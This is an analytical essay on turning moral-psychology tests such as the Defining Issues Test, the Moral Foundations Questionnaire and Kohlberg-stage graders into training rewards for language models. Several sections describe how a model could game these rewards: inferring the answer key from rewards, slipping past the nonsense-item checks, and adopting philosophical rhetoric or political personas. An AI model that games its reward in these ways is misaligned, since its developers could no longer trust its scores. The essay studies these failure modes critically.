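# Using moral-psychology tests as training targets for language models

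## What moral-psychology tests measure and how a score becomes a training signal

Moral psychologists study how people judge right and wrong, and they have built standard tests to measure those judgments. Two widely used tests are the Defining Issues Test (DIT), in which people rate and rank considerations bearing on moral dilemmas, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), in which people report how much they care about each of several kinds of moral concern. Psychologists designed both for people, but in the 2020s researchers began giving them to language models. Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave the DIT to seven models and reported in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* that GPT-4 scored about as high as a typical graduate student. Developers could easily go from measuring a model's score to training the model until it scores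 the way they want.

Using a test score as a training signal means using it to change the respondent as well as to measure it. When a student fills in a moral questionnaire, her score is evidence of how she already thinks about moral questions, and taking the test leaves her outlook much the same. A developer who trains a language model on the same items scores its answers, adjusts the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely, and repeats this thousands of times. This process changes the model in whatever way raises the score most easily, which may or may not be the way the test's designers intended.

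### Why psychologists believe a human score

Nobody can directly observe how mature a person's moral reasoning is or how strongly they care about loyalty. Psychologists call such properties constructs. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Because this link is assumed, researchers have to show that performance on a test does reflect the attribute.

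Reliability, the consistency of a measurement, is only a small part of the answer. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms every morning for someone who weighs 80 is reliable but wrong. Psychologists often report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that approaches 1 when people's answers to the items on a scale correlate strongly. For the DIT, *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) reports an alpha in the upper 0.70s to low 0.80s, and about the same consistency when people take the test twice. Reliability varies more across the MFQ's scales. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, a protocol for a study of online donations, lists values from 0.65 for fairness to 0.84 for purity.

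The harder requirement is construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else, such as wording or test-taking skill. Cronbach and Meehl explained how to establish it with an imaginary test, X. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one). This could be because X measures proneness to anxiety, but X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat more over a failed exam. More evidence can separate the two explanations. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than other groups. Equally important, X hardly correlates with social class or career aims, as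 it would be expected to if it measured ambition.

Rest and colleagues made this kind of case for the DIT. In samples of people with different levels of schooling, education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variance in scores. Across a dozen studies of college students, scores rose by about 0.8 standard deviations between the first year and the last. Scores also correlate in the 0.60s with separate tests of how well people understand moral arguments. The scores predict these things over and above verbal ability and general intelligence, which weakens the objection that the DIT really measures reading ability. One review found a statistically significant link between scores and 32 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour or good professional decisions.

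Even in people, questionnaire scores for general moral values predict behaviour only modestly. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) reviewed earlier studies and found that the significant correlations between general moral values and specific behaviours did not exceed the range of 0.2 to 0.3, which is at most 4 to 9 percent of the variance in behaviour. In their own three studies, which included the MFQ, general values also predicted everyday behaviour poorly, and values worded for the particular situation predicted it somewhat better.

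All of this evidence also comes from people who had not been drilled on the test items. *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) pooled four studies with 502 participants in which DIT scores rose after programmes meant to develop moral judgment, and it counted the rise as evidence for the test. That inference is reasonable because the programmes aimed at moral judgment and the test served as a separate check. If the teachers had handed out the answer key, scores would also have risen, but the rise would have shown nothing about the students' judgment. Training a model directly on the score is much closer to handing out the answer key.

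### The two traditions behind the tests

The DIT grew out of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's 1969 theory of moral development, which described six stages in three levels. At the pre-conventional level, people reason from fear of punishment (Stage 1) and then from self-interest and the trading of favours (Stage 2). At the conventional level, they look to the approval of others (Stage 3) and then to law, rules and social order (Stage 4). At the post-conventional level, they appeal to a social contract and individual rights, even against existing law (Stage 5), or to universal principles (Stage 6). In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Someone reasoning at Stage 1 would think about prison, someone at Stage 4 about what would happen to the law if people broke it whenever they had a good reason, and someone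 at Stage 5 or 6 about whether a right to life outranks a right to property. Rest and colleagues loosened the scheme by treating development as a gradual shift towards using the higher stages more and the lower ones less, but they still held, like Kohlberg, that "higher is better".

The MFQ is based on moral foundations theory. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt et al., 2013) compares the moral mind to the tongue, because everyone shares a few taste receptors and each culture builds its own cuisine on them. The theory originally listed five such shared foundations and links each to a problem that human ancestors had to solve. It links care to protecting children, fairness to benefiting from two-way partnerships, loyalty to holding coalitions together, authority to getting along within hierarchies, and purity (also called sanctity) to avoiding disease. *A Survey on Moral Foundation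 Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco et al., 2024) follows the usual grouping into individualizing foundations (care and fairness), which concern the treatment of individuals, and binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity), which concern the cohesion of groups. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek et al., 2011) presented the MFQ as a way to measure all these concerns, because existing tests covered little beyond empathy and justice.

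### Where a score can enter training

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. Developers can use a test score at several points in this process, and some uses optimize for the score far more strongly than others.

The mildest way to use a test score is selection. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They can test each checkpoint and keep the highest scorer. The model is not trained to raise its test score, so selection can do no better than the best checkpoint saved, and checkpoints with equal scores may differ in every other respect. If the test is unreliable and gives somewhat different results on each run, part of the lead of the best of twenty checkpoints is due to luck, and its score will tend to fall on a second run.

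Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on the test items themselves, using examples of the desired answers. Developers write an answer to each item, and training raises the probability that the model gives that answer. For a DIT dilemma, the answer can be as short as four item numbers in order of importance. A model can satisfy the training objective by learning those numbers, regardless of how it arrives at them or how it would rank the considerations in a dilemma outside the training set. Developers can partly address this by rewording the items or including a written justification in each example answer. However, learning to write that kind of justification doesn't show that the model reasons that way.

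In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Developers usually optimize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The scorer can be the test's own answer key, which uses only the ratings and rankings and ignores any reasoning the model writes. It can also be a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's outputs. A reward model built from a test's categories could estimate the Kohlberg stage of a free-text argument, or how strongly a reply expresses care. Much of the material for building one already exists. Zangari and colleagues review language models that researchers have fine-tuned to detect moral foundations in text, and developers could use such a detector as a reward model by training another model to raise its score.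 Free text gives the trained model more room than a ranking does, because it can try any phrasing, including phrasings that score well for reasons the reward model's builders never considered.

Steering changes a model's answers without changing its weights, using a prompt or a vector that developers add to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Developers optimize the wording of the prompt, or the direction and strength of the vector, and the model behaves as before once these are removed. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tried a range of prompts on a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and kept for each foundation the prompt that raised its MFQ score most relative to the others. They then used these prompts in a dialogue with the model about giving money to the charity Save the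 Children. With the prompt for care, the model gave 39 percent less than with the prompt for loyalty. The prompts had not been selected for their effect on donations, but they changed donations anyway, in a direction few people would have guessed from the names of the foundations. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a changed moral profile from the effect of the particular words in each prompt, and it used only 20 runs per prompt.

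### Maximum, point and distribution

Whichever route developers take, they also have to decide what counts as success. With a maximum target, a higher score is always better. This suits the Defining Issues Test (DIT), because Kohlberg's theory ranks the stages of moral reasoning. But it gives training no natural stopping point, because a model that scores above most graduate students still earns reward for the next point.

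A point target is a chosen score, or a chosen profile of scores on the separate scales of one test. The MFQ suits this kind of target. Graham and colleagues call their project "descriptive, not normative", and nothing in the theory makes a high purity score better or worse than a low one, so whoever picks the profile has to justify it on other grounds. A point target also needs a measure of distance. Abdulhai and colleagues compared models with human groups by adding up the absolute differences between the model's score and the group's average on each of the five foundations. They used the sum to describe models, but a developer could train a model to shrink it. Using this sum means treating a one-point miss on care the same as a one-point miss on purity, which is a moral judgment of sorts that a developer could easily make without noticing.

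The third possible target is the distribution of answers in a population. Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 to an item on a scale from 0 to 5, and the other half answer 5. The average is 3, so a model that answers 3 every time perfectly matches a point target set at that average, although nobody in the country gave that answer. To match the distribution, the model would have to answer 1 in about half of its runs and 5 in the other half. Even a model that matches the distribution on every item could miss the correlations between items. People who care more about authority also tend to care more about purity, but the two concerns could be unrelated across the model's simulated respondents.

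The kind of target does not depend on the test. The GPT-3 prompts just described were meant to maximize MFQ scores, one foundation at a time, and a developer could equally train a model towards the average DIT score of some profession.

All three kinds of target are open to the Goodhart effect, in which optimizing a measure weakens its link to what it is supposed to measure. For instance, training a model on DIT items may raise its score without improving its moral reasoning. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *Machine Psychometrics* that human testing has long had similar problems, such as coaching and leaked test items. They argue that the problem is worse for artificial systems, because developers can train them on material that resembles the public tests, and the systems can learn the style of a good answer without acquiring a stable disposition to match. This is an argument,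 not a measurement, but their example is familiar. A model can write "I may be wrong" while its confidence remains poorly matched to how often it is right.

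## Rewarding a high score on the Defining Issues Test

The DIT is probably the easiest moral-psychology test to turn into a reward. It is multiple choice, so a program can score it instantly, and the theory behind it already ranks some answers above others. What a model would learn from the reward depends on exactly what the score counts.

### From dilemma to score

The DIT's items are behind a paywall, but Tanmay and colleagues wrote and published four new dilemmas in the same format. In one of them, a software engineer called Timmy discovers a bug that puts many customers' privacy at risk. Only he knows how to fix it, and fixing it now would mean missing his best friend's wedding, where he has promised to officiate.

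The respondent first chooses whether Timmy should attend the wedding or fix the bug, or answers that they can't decide. They then rate the importance of twelve considerations and rank the top four. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), one consideration is whether Timmy's employer will fire him if he doesn't fix the bug. Another is whether conscience and loyalty to a friend mean that he should attend the wedding. Most considerations have a stage label that the respondent never sees.

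The considerations are deliberately short and cryptic. Rest and colleagues assume that someone who already thinks in terms of rights, for example, will recognise a fragment of an argument about rights, complete it and rank it highly. They assume that someone who doesn't think that way will find the fragment confusing or unconvincing and move on.

The test's main result, the P score, uses only the four ranks. A post-conventional consideration (Stage 5 or 6) earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth. Suppose a respondent ranks items 12, 7, 3 and 9, in that order, and only items 12 and 3 are post-conventional. They earn 4 + 2 = 6 of the 10 available points on that dilemma, or 60 percent. The original test has six dilemmas, worth 60 points in all, and the P score is the percentage of those points the respondent earns. The highest possible score is 95, because some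 dilemmas have only three post-conventional items to rank.

### How language models scored in 2023 and 2024

Tanmay and colleagues gave each model 48 versions of every dilemma, with the considerations and possible actions in different orders, because models often favour certain positions in a list. GPT-3 often ranked the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 highest, regardless of their content. It scored 29.84, close to the 30.56 expected from random ranking, while GPT-4 scored 55.68. In surveys of people, junior high school students scored about 20, senior high school students about 30, college students and average adults between 40 and 46, and graduate students between 53 and 63.

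GPT-4's scores varied widely between dilemmas. In a later paper, the same four researchers (Khandelwal and colleagues) report its English score for each one. GPT-4 scored 87 out of 90 on whether a principal should stop a controversial student newspaper. It scored 31 on whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life, where random ranking would earn 25. Its graduate-level average therefore doesn't mean that it reasoned at that level on every dilemma.

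Memorised answers don't seem to explain the result. GPT-4 averaged 55.6 on the five published DIT dilemmas and 55.8 on the four new ones, which it could not have seen in training. Random ranking would score about 28 on the published set and 33 on the new one, so GPT-4 did only slightly better on the published set relative to chance.

Khandelwal and colleagues then translated all nine dilemmas into five other languages and tested three models. Their average P scores were:

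| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Swahili | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| ChatGPT | 48.1 | 51.2 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama2-Chat | 48.9 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 30.3 | not tested |

On the Heinz dilemma alone, GPT-4 scored 64 in English and 27 in Hindi. Translating the questionnaire would not lower a person's moral maturity that much. The researchers machine-translated both the questions and the answers, which may have lowered the scores somewhat, even though native speakers checked the dilemmas. The simplest explanation, though, is that the models handled Hindi and Swahili less well than English.

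That explanation fits the objection, made by Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow in 1995, that the DIT measures verbal ability. Rest and colleagues replied that DIT scores still correlated at 0.36 with political attitudes after researchers controlled for scores on a general ability test. This is decent evidence that the DIT measures more than verbal ability in people, but verbal skill and moral reasoning are much harder to separate in a language model, and a rise in the P score during training could come from either.

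In a small trial reported in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, Han (2023) gave ChatGPT the behavioral DIT, a simplified version of the test with 24 questions and three options each. ChatGPT chose the post-conventional option 11 times, for a score of 45.83. This put it at the 40th percentile of 1,596 undergraduates, whose median score was 50. One more post-conventional answer would have raised ChatGPT's score to the median.

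All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The scores suggest that training would have started well above chance but well below the maximum, with large differences across dilemmas and languages. Tanmay and colleagues listed training models specifically to improve their moral reasoning as an open problem.

### What the reward leaves open

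For a single dilemma, the P score gives this reward:

R = 10 × (4p₁ + 3p₂ + 2p₃ + p₄)

Here p₁ is 1 if the consideration ranked first is post-conventional and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other three ranks. Timmy's dilemma has four post-conventional considerations, so all 24 ways of ordering those four in the top ranks earn the full 100. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to work out which principle matters most in Timmy's situation.

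The formula also leaves out the action choice, so a model gets the same reward whether it recommends the wedding or the bug fix. Psychologists had a good reason to omit the choice, since they wanted to measure how people think about a dilemma rather than which side they take. But a developer whose model gives advice or acts for users cares a great deal about which side the model takes.

The published results show that a model's choice and its score can diverge widely. One DIT dilemma asks whether a shop manager should hire a minority applicant whom the customers would disfavour. The models leaned towards hiring the applicant in all the languages that Khandelwal and colleagues tested. Yet their P scores on that dilemma in English were 22, 28 and 40, around the 33 that random ranking would earn. Training on the P score would push the models to change their reasons, but it would neither reward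 nor penalise their decision.

The test also has a small, fixed set of items. Its six dilemmas have twelve considerations each, and around twenty of these 72 items are post-conventional. A model that learns which ones they are will get a top score without weighing any of the considerations. Supervised fine-tuning would teach it this answer key directly, and in reinforcement learning it could work out the key from the rewards. For example, if it moves a new item into first place, keeps the other three ranks the same and gains 40 points, then the new item is post-conventional and the old one was not. Training involves thousands of attempts, which is more than enough to classify all 72 items this way.

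Developers could look for this kind of rote learning by training a model on the original test and then giving it the DIT2, the 1999 revision with new dilemmas. In people, scores on the two versions correlate at up to 0.79, which is about as high as the tests' reliability allows. If the model's score rose on the original but not on the DIT2, the model would have learned little beyond the original items.

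A rise on both versions would be harder to interpret, because Rest and colleagues wrote the new dilemmas as close parallels of the old ones. For example, the DIT2 replaces Heinz and the drug with a father who considers stealing food for his starving family. A model could raise its score on both tests by learning that considerations about rights and fair procedures earn points. It would then be good at recognising post-conventional considerations, without necessarily giving them weight in its decisions.

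More varied dilemmas are easy to produce. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, had a Llama model generate 144 new scenarios from 16 dilemmas in the DIT and two related instruments. Their purpose was to study moral decisions in six languages, not to extend the DIT. To use such scenarios for a P score, someone would still have to write twelve considerations for each one and decide which stage each consideration represents.

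### The test's own safeguards

The DIT already includes a few "M items", considerations that use lofty language but mean nothing. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* explains that these items catch respondents who are trying to fake a high score. People who don't understand the real arguments can't tell them from impressive nonsense, so they will rank some of the nonsense highly.

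Scorers weight the ranks of the M items as they do those of the post-conventional items, with 4 points for first place and so on. Under the original rules, an M total of 8 or more across the test invalidates the whole answer sheet. The newer rules discard the sheet only if the total is above 10.

This check works for people because nobody tells them during the test which items count. A model in training gets that information from the reward, because M items earn none. Ranking one first loses the model 4 of the 10 points on that dilemma, so training will quickly make the mistake rare. A perfectly trained model might still rank an M item fourth in the three dilemmas that have no fourth post-conventional item, which would add 3 points to its M total, far below either cutoff. An optimized model would therefore pass the check easily, whether or not it understood the arguments.

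The M items would be more informative on new dilemmas that developers had kept out of training. A model that had only learned to prefer grand vocabulary might rate unfamiliar nonsense items as important.

The other refinement is a different score, N2, which Rest and colleagues proposed in 1997. It came out of a study of dental students who took an ethics course. After the course, the students gave more priority to post-conventional considerations, and they also rejected simplistic ones more firmly. The P score misses the second change because it ignores the ratings. N2 adds a component that captures it:

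D = (average rating of Stage 5 and 6 items − average rating of Stage 2 and 3 items) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings of all these items

To calculate N2, scorers multiply D by three, add it to the P score and rescale the total to make it comparable with P scores. N2 generally detects differences in education and the effects of teaching better than the P score does, although the two correlate at about 0.95.

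If the P score were the reward, a model could rate Timmy's fear of losing his job as extremely important without being penalized, provided it ranked other items on top. Using N2 instead would lower the reward for that rating.

However, because D is divided by the standard deviation, a model can get the highest possible D while rating self-interest almost as important as justice. Suppose a test has equal numbers of high-stage and low-stage items. A model that rates every high-stage item 5 and every low-stage item 1 has a difference of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so D is 2, the highest possible value. A model that rates them 4 and 3 has a difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so D is again 2 and the reward is the same. N2 rewards a model for sorting the items cleanly, which again requires only the answer key.

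### Whether later stages are better

Even if a model's reasoning really became more post-conventional, this would be an improvement only if later stages are better than earlier ones. Rest and colleagues believe they are, and their main evidence is that people move towards the later stages with age and education. In their 1999 sample, average P scores were 23.0 in ninth grade, 28.7 among new college students, 33.7 among college seniors and 53.9 in graduate and professional school.

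These figures provide little evidence about scores near the ceiling. The standard deviation in the graduate group was 13.1, so a score of 95 would be about three standard deviations above the group's average. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, the highest scorers in early research were professionals in political science and philosophy, and Rest used them to anchor the top of the scale. A developer who maximizes the P score would push the model's score well above those of the people whose development was used to interpret the scale, and the human data don't show that a score of 95 is better than one of 65.

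The psychologist Carol Gilligan raised a more basic objection in 1982: Kohlberg's scheme, she argued, ranks care for particular people below abstract rights and principles, and so undervalues a way of thinking more common among women. Rest and colleagues answer that the DIT is equally valid for men and women, and their 1999 sample showed no significant difference between men's and women's scores. This addresses the charge that the test marks women down, but not the charge that it gives lower scores to reasoning based on care.

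The DIT combines Stages 2 and 3 into a single "personal interest" category, which covers both direct advantages to oneself and concern for maintaining good relationships. The N2 score subtracts the ratings of this whole category, so a model trained on N2 would get a higher reward for treating a friendship as unimportant, just as it would for treating its user's selfish advantage as unimportant.

Rest and colleagues partly accept the point by limiting the test's scope. They distinguish macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and cooperation between strangers, from micromorality, which concerns face-to-face relationships. They write that impartiality is a virtue in macromorality, while loyalty, dedicated care and partiality are virtues in micromorality. They say Kohlberg's approach is more relevant to macromorality.

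That limit is sensible for a psychological test, but the effects of rewarding a high score won't necessarily stay within it. People ask language models about workplace quarrels and ageing parents as well as about civil disobedience. If training on the DIT changed how a model reasoned in general, the model could apply the standards of macromorality in conversations where they fit badly.

Critics have also argued that the scheme reflects the values of individualistic societies, mostly in the global North. Kohlberg interviewed people about dilemmas and found very little post-conventional thinking, which could mean that the top stages describe a particular culture's ideal. Rest and colleagues blame the interviews, which give people no credit for ideas they hold but can't put into words. A large part of what they call their neo-Kohlbergian approach is asking people to recognise considerations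 instead of producing them. They also no longer define the highest development by the views of one philosopher, John Rawls, but they still claim that later stages are better.

Rest and colleagues' argument about tacit knowledge explains why a multiple-choice test can work for people. If a person ranks a cryptic fragment highly, she has probably supplied the missing argument from her own way of thinking. This inference is weaker for a model that has read a lot of moral psychology, and it fails for a model trained on the answer key. Rest and colleagues also suspected that people in interviews sometimes repeat what they take psychologists to be saying, and a trained model could do the same on a ranking test.

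### Development or politics

Another group of critics thinks the DIT measures political outlook. Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) asked students to complete the test as themselves and then as someone with different politics would. Conservatives who answered as radicals raised their P scores. Pretending to be radicals should not have raised their scores if the test measured a capacity they had not yet developed. In Rest and colleagues' summary, Emler and his co-authors concluded that the DIT is really "liberalism-conservatism masquerading as developmental capacity".

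Other researchers have tried similar role-playing designs, with mixed results. In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, 75 politically active young adults completed a measure of moral reasoning from their own perspective and from a contrasting one. The results supported Emler's reading. Accounting researchers later found that students who were not liberal did not raise their DIT scores when they answered from a liberal perspective. *The Influence of Political Ideology on DIT Scores*, also from accounting, rejects the idea that an embedded ideology makes the test invalid. Barnett, Evens and Rest replied to Emler's group in 1995, and the group responded in 1998.

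The scores correlate with political attitudes, typically at between 0.40 and 0.60. In one sample that Rest and colleagues reanalysed, the P score correlated at −0.58 with support for law and order. Researchers accept the correlation but disagree about its cause. Rest thinks people who develop post-conventional reasoning come to favour civil liberties partly as a result, while Emler thinks the post-conventional items simply sound like things liberals say.

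The best evidence for Rest's view comes from the 1999 study. Rest and colleagues gave participants a 40-item inventory of attitudes to rights, on topics such as abortion, free speech and the treatment of people accused of crimes. The P score correlated at 0.48 with support for civil liberties. When they controlled for religious fundamentalism and participants' self-ratings on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, the correlation was still 0.40. For the DIT2 scored with N2, the correlation was 0.50 without these controls and 0.51 with them.

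This shows that the DIT captures more than the label people choose for their politics, but it is weaker evidence that the DIT captures something other than politics. A five-point self-rating is a crude measure, and two people who call themselves moderate may disagree about half the issues in the inventory. The inventory is also political. Its designer chose most of the items by looking for statements that divided a civil-liberties group from a group that backed rights only for some people. A test full of liberal-sounding considerations would probably predict answers to such items whether or not it measured moral development.

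Even if Rest is right about how people develop, Emler's experiment matters for training because it suggests that adopting a political persona can be enough to raise the score. Language models imitate personas readily, and a model would earn the same reward for a high P score whether it had become better at moral reasoning or had learned to answer like a civil libertarian. If the persona carried over to other conversations, developers could change the model's views on abortion or religion in schools while believing that they had made it more mature. They could check for this by giving it the rights inventory before and after training.

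### Teaching, coaching and conduct

People can raise their DIT scores through education, without faking. Rest and colleagues cite a review of more than 50 programmes, in which those based on discussing moral dilemmas raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations, while comparison groups gained 0.09. These discussion programmes, which required people to defend their views and listen to others, had a moderate effect.

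A model's answers can also change with very little teaching. After the test described above, Han returned to the dilemma of the escaped prisoner. ChatGPT had answered that a neighbour should report the man to the police, with reasons about upholding the law. Han asked it to read Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, which moral psychologists regard as exemplary post-conventional reasoning, and draw out its moral lessons, then reconsider the dilemma using those lessons. Its new answer was that the neighbour should not report the man, with reasons about rehabilitation and balancing justice with mercy.

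Han takes this as a sign that the model can learn morally from indirect material. The model could equally have been complying, since he had told it what to take into account. The trial was one conversation with no comparison text, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a short prompt can change both a model's decision and the stage of its reasons.

The value of a higher score also depends on how closely scores correlate with good conduct in people. Counts of significant results are a poor guide to this because they don't show how strong the links are. The counts can also be inconsistent: the review mentioned earlier reported significant links for 32 of 47 measures, but the Center's own web page gives the figure as 37 of 47.

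The 1997 paper reports that, among people researchers had followed for ten years, the P score correlated at 0.32 with community involvement and at 0.39 with service activity, so it accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the variance in each. It also correlated at 0.38 with occupational prestige, which is a poor measure of good behaviour. The samples were small (57 to 95 people), and the measures of community life came from interviews with the participants.

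The psychologists behind the test designed the "utilizer" score as one way to improve predictions of behaviour from moral judgment. Unlike the P score, it takes into account the action a person chooses, measuring how well that action matches the considerations they rank highest. A person who ranks considerations about rights highest but decides on other grounds gets a low utilizer score. A model that did the same on every dilemma would lose no reward if the reward were based on the P score alone.

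## Grading free-text moral reasoning by developmental stage

A multiple-choice test can't reward how a model argues, because the model never writes an argument. Developers could instead let the model answer a dilemma in its own words, have a second model, the grader, assign the answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages, and use the stage number as the reward. The model could no longer score well by memorising which items count. But the grader would have only the model's wording to judge, and current models already write answers that score near the top of the scale.

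### How a stage grader works

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, built a grader of this kind to measure models rather than train them. They gave a language model Kohlberg's framework and one answer to a dilemma, and it returned a stage, a confidence score and a short explanation, plus a second stage if the answer was borderline. A developer could use the main stage as a reward from 1 to 6, or average the two stages so that a partial move to a higher stage also raises the reward.

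A borrowed phrase can look the same as a considered argument when the grader reads only one written answer. For example, the answer might be that Heinz should steal the drug because everyone has a right to life. People in Kohlberg's interviews had to defend their arguments, so repeating that phrase might not have been enough, but the grader asks no follow-up questions.

Even human scorers found it hard to separate an argument's content from its structure. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) reports that Kohlberg spent the last decade of his life on a scoring system meant to do this. The distinction matters because the same content can appear at different stages. Someone who says we must respect human rights because the constitution guarantees them is appealing to existing law, which is Stage 4 reasoning even though it is about rights. A good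 grader would have to assess how the argument works. A grader that only looked for words like "rights" and "dignity" would get this answer wrong, and a model trained on its scores would soon learn to exploit the error.

Even a perfect grader would grade the explanation, not the process that led to the decision. Rest and colleagues make this point about people, who can report what they concluded but can't reliably report how they got there. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments in which language models' written reasoning also left out what had driven their answers.

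### Thirteen models near the top of the scale

Kasat and colleagues tested 13 models, from the small Ministral 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They used six dilemmas: Heinz and the drug, a runaway trolley, a lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Their prompts asked for a direct answer, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to respond as a moral philosopher. They collected three answers for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt, more than 600 in total. They used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 as judges to grade the answers.

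| Kohlberg stage | Model answers | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86 percent of the model answers, compared with about 20 percent in the human reference. Model averages ranged from 5.00 (Qwen3-32B) to 6.00 (Qwen3-235B in thinking mode), and even Ministral 8B averaged 5.17. The averages varied little by dilemma, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley.

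The 86 percent figure for Stages 5 and 6 may be too low. The shares in the table imply an average stage of 5.12, but the 13 model averages in the paper's appendix have a mean of 5.38. One of the paper's charts also shows Stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11 percent each, which would put the share in Stages 5 and 6 at roughly 98 percent. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it hardly matters to a developer because the models are near the top of the scale on either figure.

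All these models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones could score lower, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

### What the reward would teach

Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between answers. A common method samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Qwen3-235B received Stage 6 for every answer, so its rewards would all be equal and training would not change the model. Qwen3-32B received Stage 5 for every answer, so it too would learn nothing until the grader gave one of its answers a Stage 6.

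For most models, then, nearly all the training signal would come from the difference between Stage 5 and Stage 6, which is probably the worst part of the scale to train on. Philosophers criticised Kohlberg's definition of Stage 6 for assuming agreement on a basic moral principle where there is none. Rest and colleagues combine the two stages into a single post-conventional category and focus on the step from Stage 4 to Stage 5, which most of the models' answers have already passed.

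A model could also collect much of the remaining reward by changing its style. When Kasat and colleagues asked for an answer directly, the average stage was 5.20. Telling the model to respond as a moral philosopher raised the average to 5.61, about half the distance to the maximum. The difference between the three prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so it may be partly noise, but training would favour the philosopher's style if the grader scored it even slightly higher. Nearly all the models used the expected Stage 6 vocabulary in every one of their Stage 6 answers. A sound grader would produce this pattern if people who reason from universal principles also talk about them, but so would a grader that only counted keywords.

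The three judges gave similar average grades: 5.35 from Llama-3, 5.42 from GPT-4 and 5.47 from Claude Sonnet. Similar averages don't show that the judges agreed on individual answers, and the study didn't check their grades against human scorers. All three judges had also been through alignment training, which trains a model to give answers that people or another model judge acceptable. As Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, they could therefore all favor the same rhetoric. If so, adding more judges of the same kind to the reward would do little to correct that bias.

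Harder dilemmas might restore some room for scores to improve. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues (2025). Language models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard ethical vignettes, but several did significantly worse than humans on new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. The six classical dilemmas state plainly what is at stake, so they don't test whether a model can pick out the relevant facts. Even on the harder scenarios, a stage grader would not detect this weakness unless developers specified which facts a good answer should pick up, because an answer can appeal to universal principles and still miss the fact that mattered.

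### Is it ventriloquism?

Kasat and colleagues propose an explanation they call "moral ventriloquism", in which alignment training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it. This is plausible because training will produce more answers that mention rights, dignity and harm if the people or models judging them prefer such answers, whether or not the model uses these ideas to make decisions.

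The evidence for the hypothesis is much weaker than the evidence for the high scores. Part of the argument is that a genuine reasoner's stage should vary with model size, prompt and dilemma, and should be close to the human pattern, in which Stage 4 is the most common. This premise is doubtful, because a panel of moral philosophers would probably also score at Stages 5 and 6 on all six dilemmas, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they weren't really reasoning.

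The human reference figures are round numbers, described as estimates from the moral development literature and the Moral Machine experiment. The Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, recorded people's choices but not their reasons, so it can't supply a distribution of stages. The distribution also depends on the test format, since people show much more post-conventional reasoning on the DIT than in interviews. Fluent models have an advantage over people in any format that rewards putting arguments into words.

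The size of the gap between the models and the human reference is uncertain. Kasat and colleagues measure it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. One caption gives values from about 0.20 to 0.76 for the 13 models, but another puts every model above 0.60, and the text gives a mean of 0.71. The two captions can't both be right, and the discrepancy matters because a model at 0.20 would be fairly close to the human reference.

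The consistency result has a similar problem. Kasat and colleagues report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model across the six dilemmas, where 1 would mean the dilemma made no difference to the stage. They compare this with values well below 0.60 in people and conclude that the models are not responding to the problem at all. One of their charts, however, shows a notably low value for DeepSeek V3.1. More importantly, the statistic covers only the stage, which has little room to vary when almost every answer is a 5 or a 6. The models' decisions varied a great deal, since they broke the rule almost every time in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas and followed it almost every time in the doctor's dilemma.

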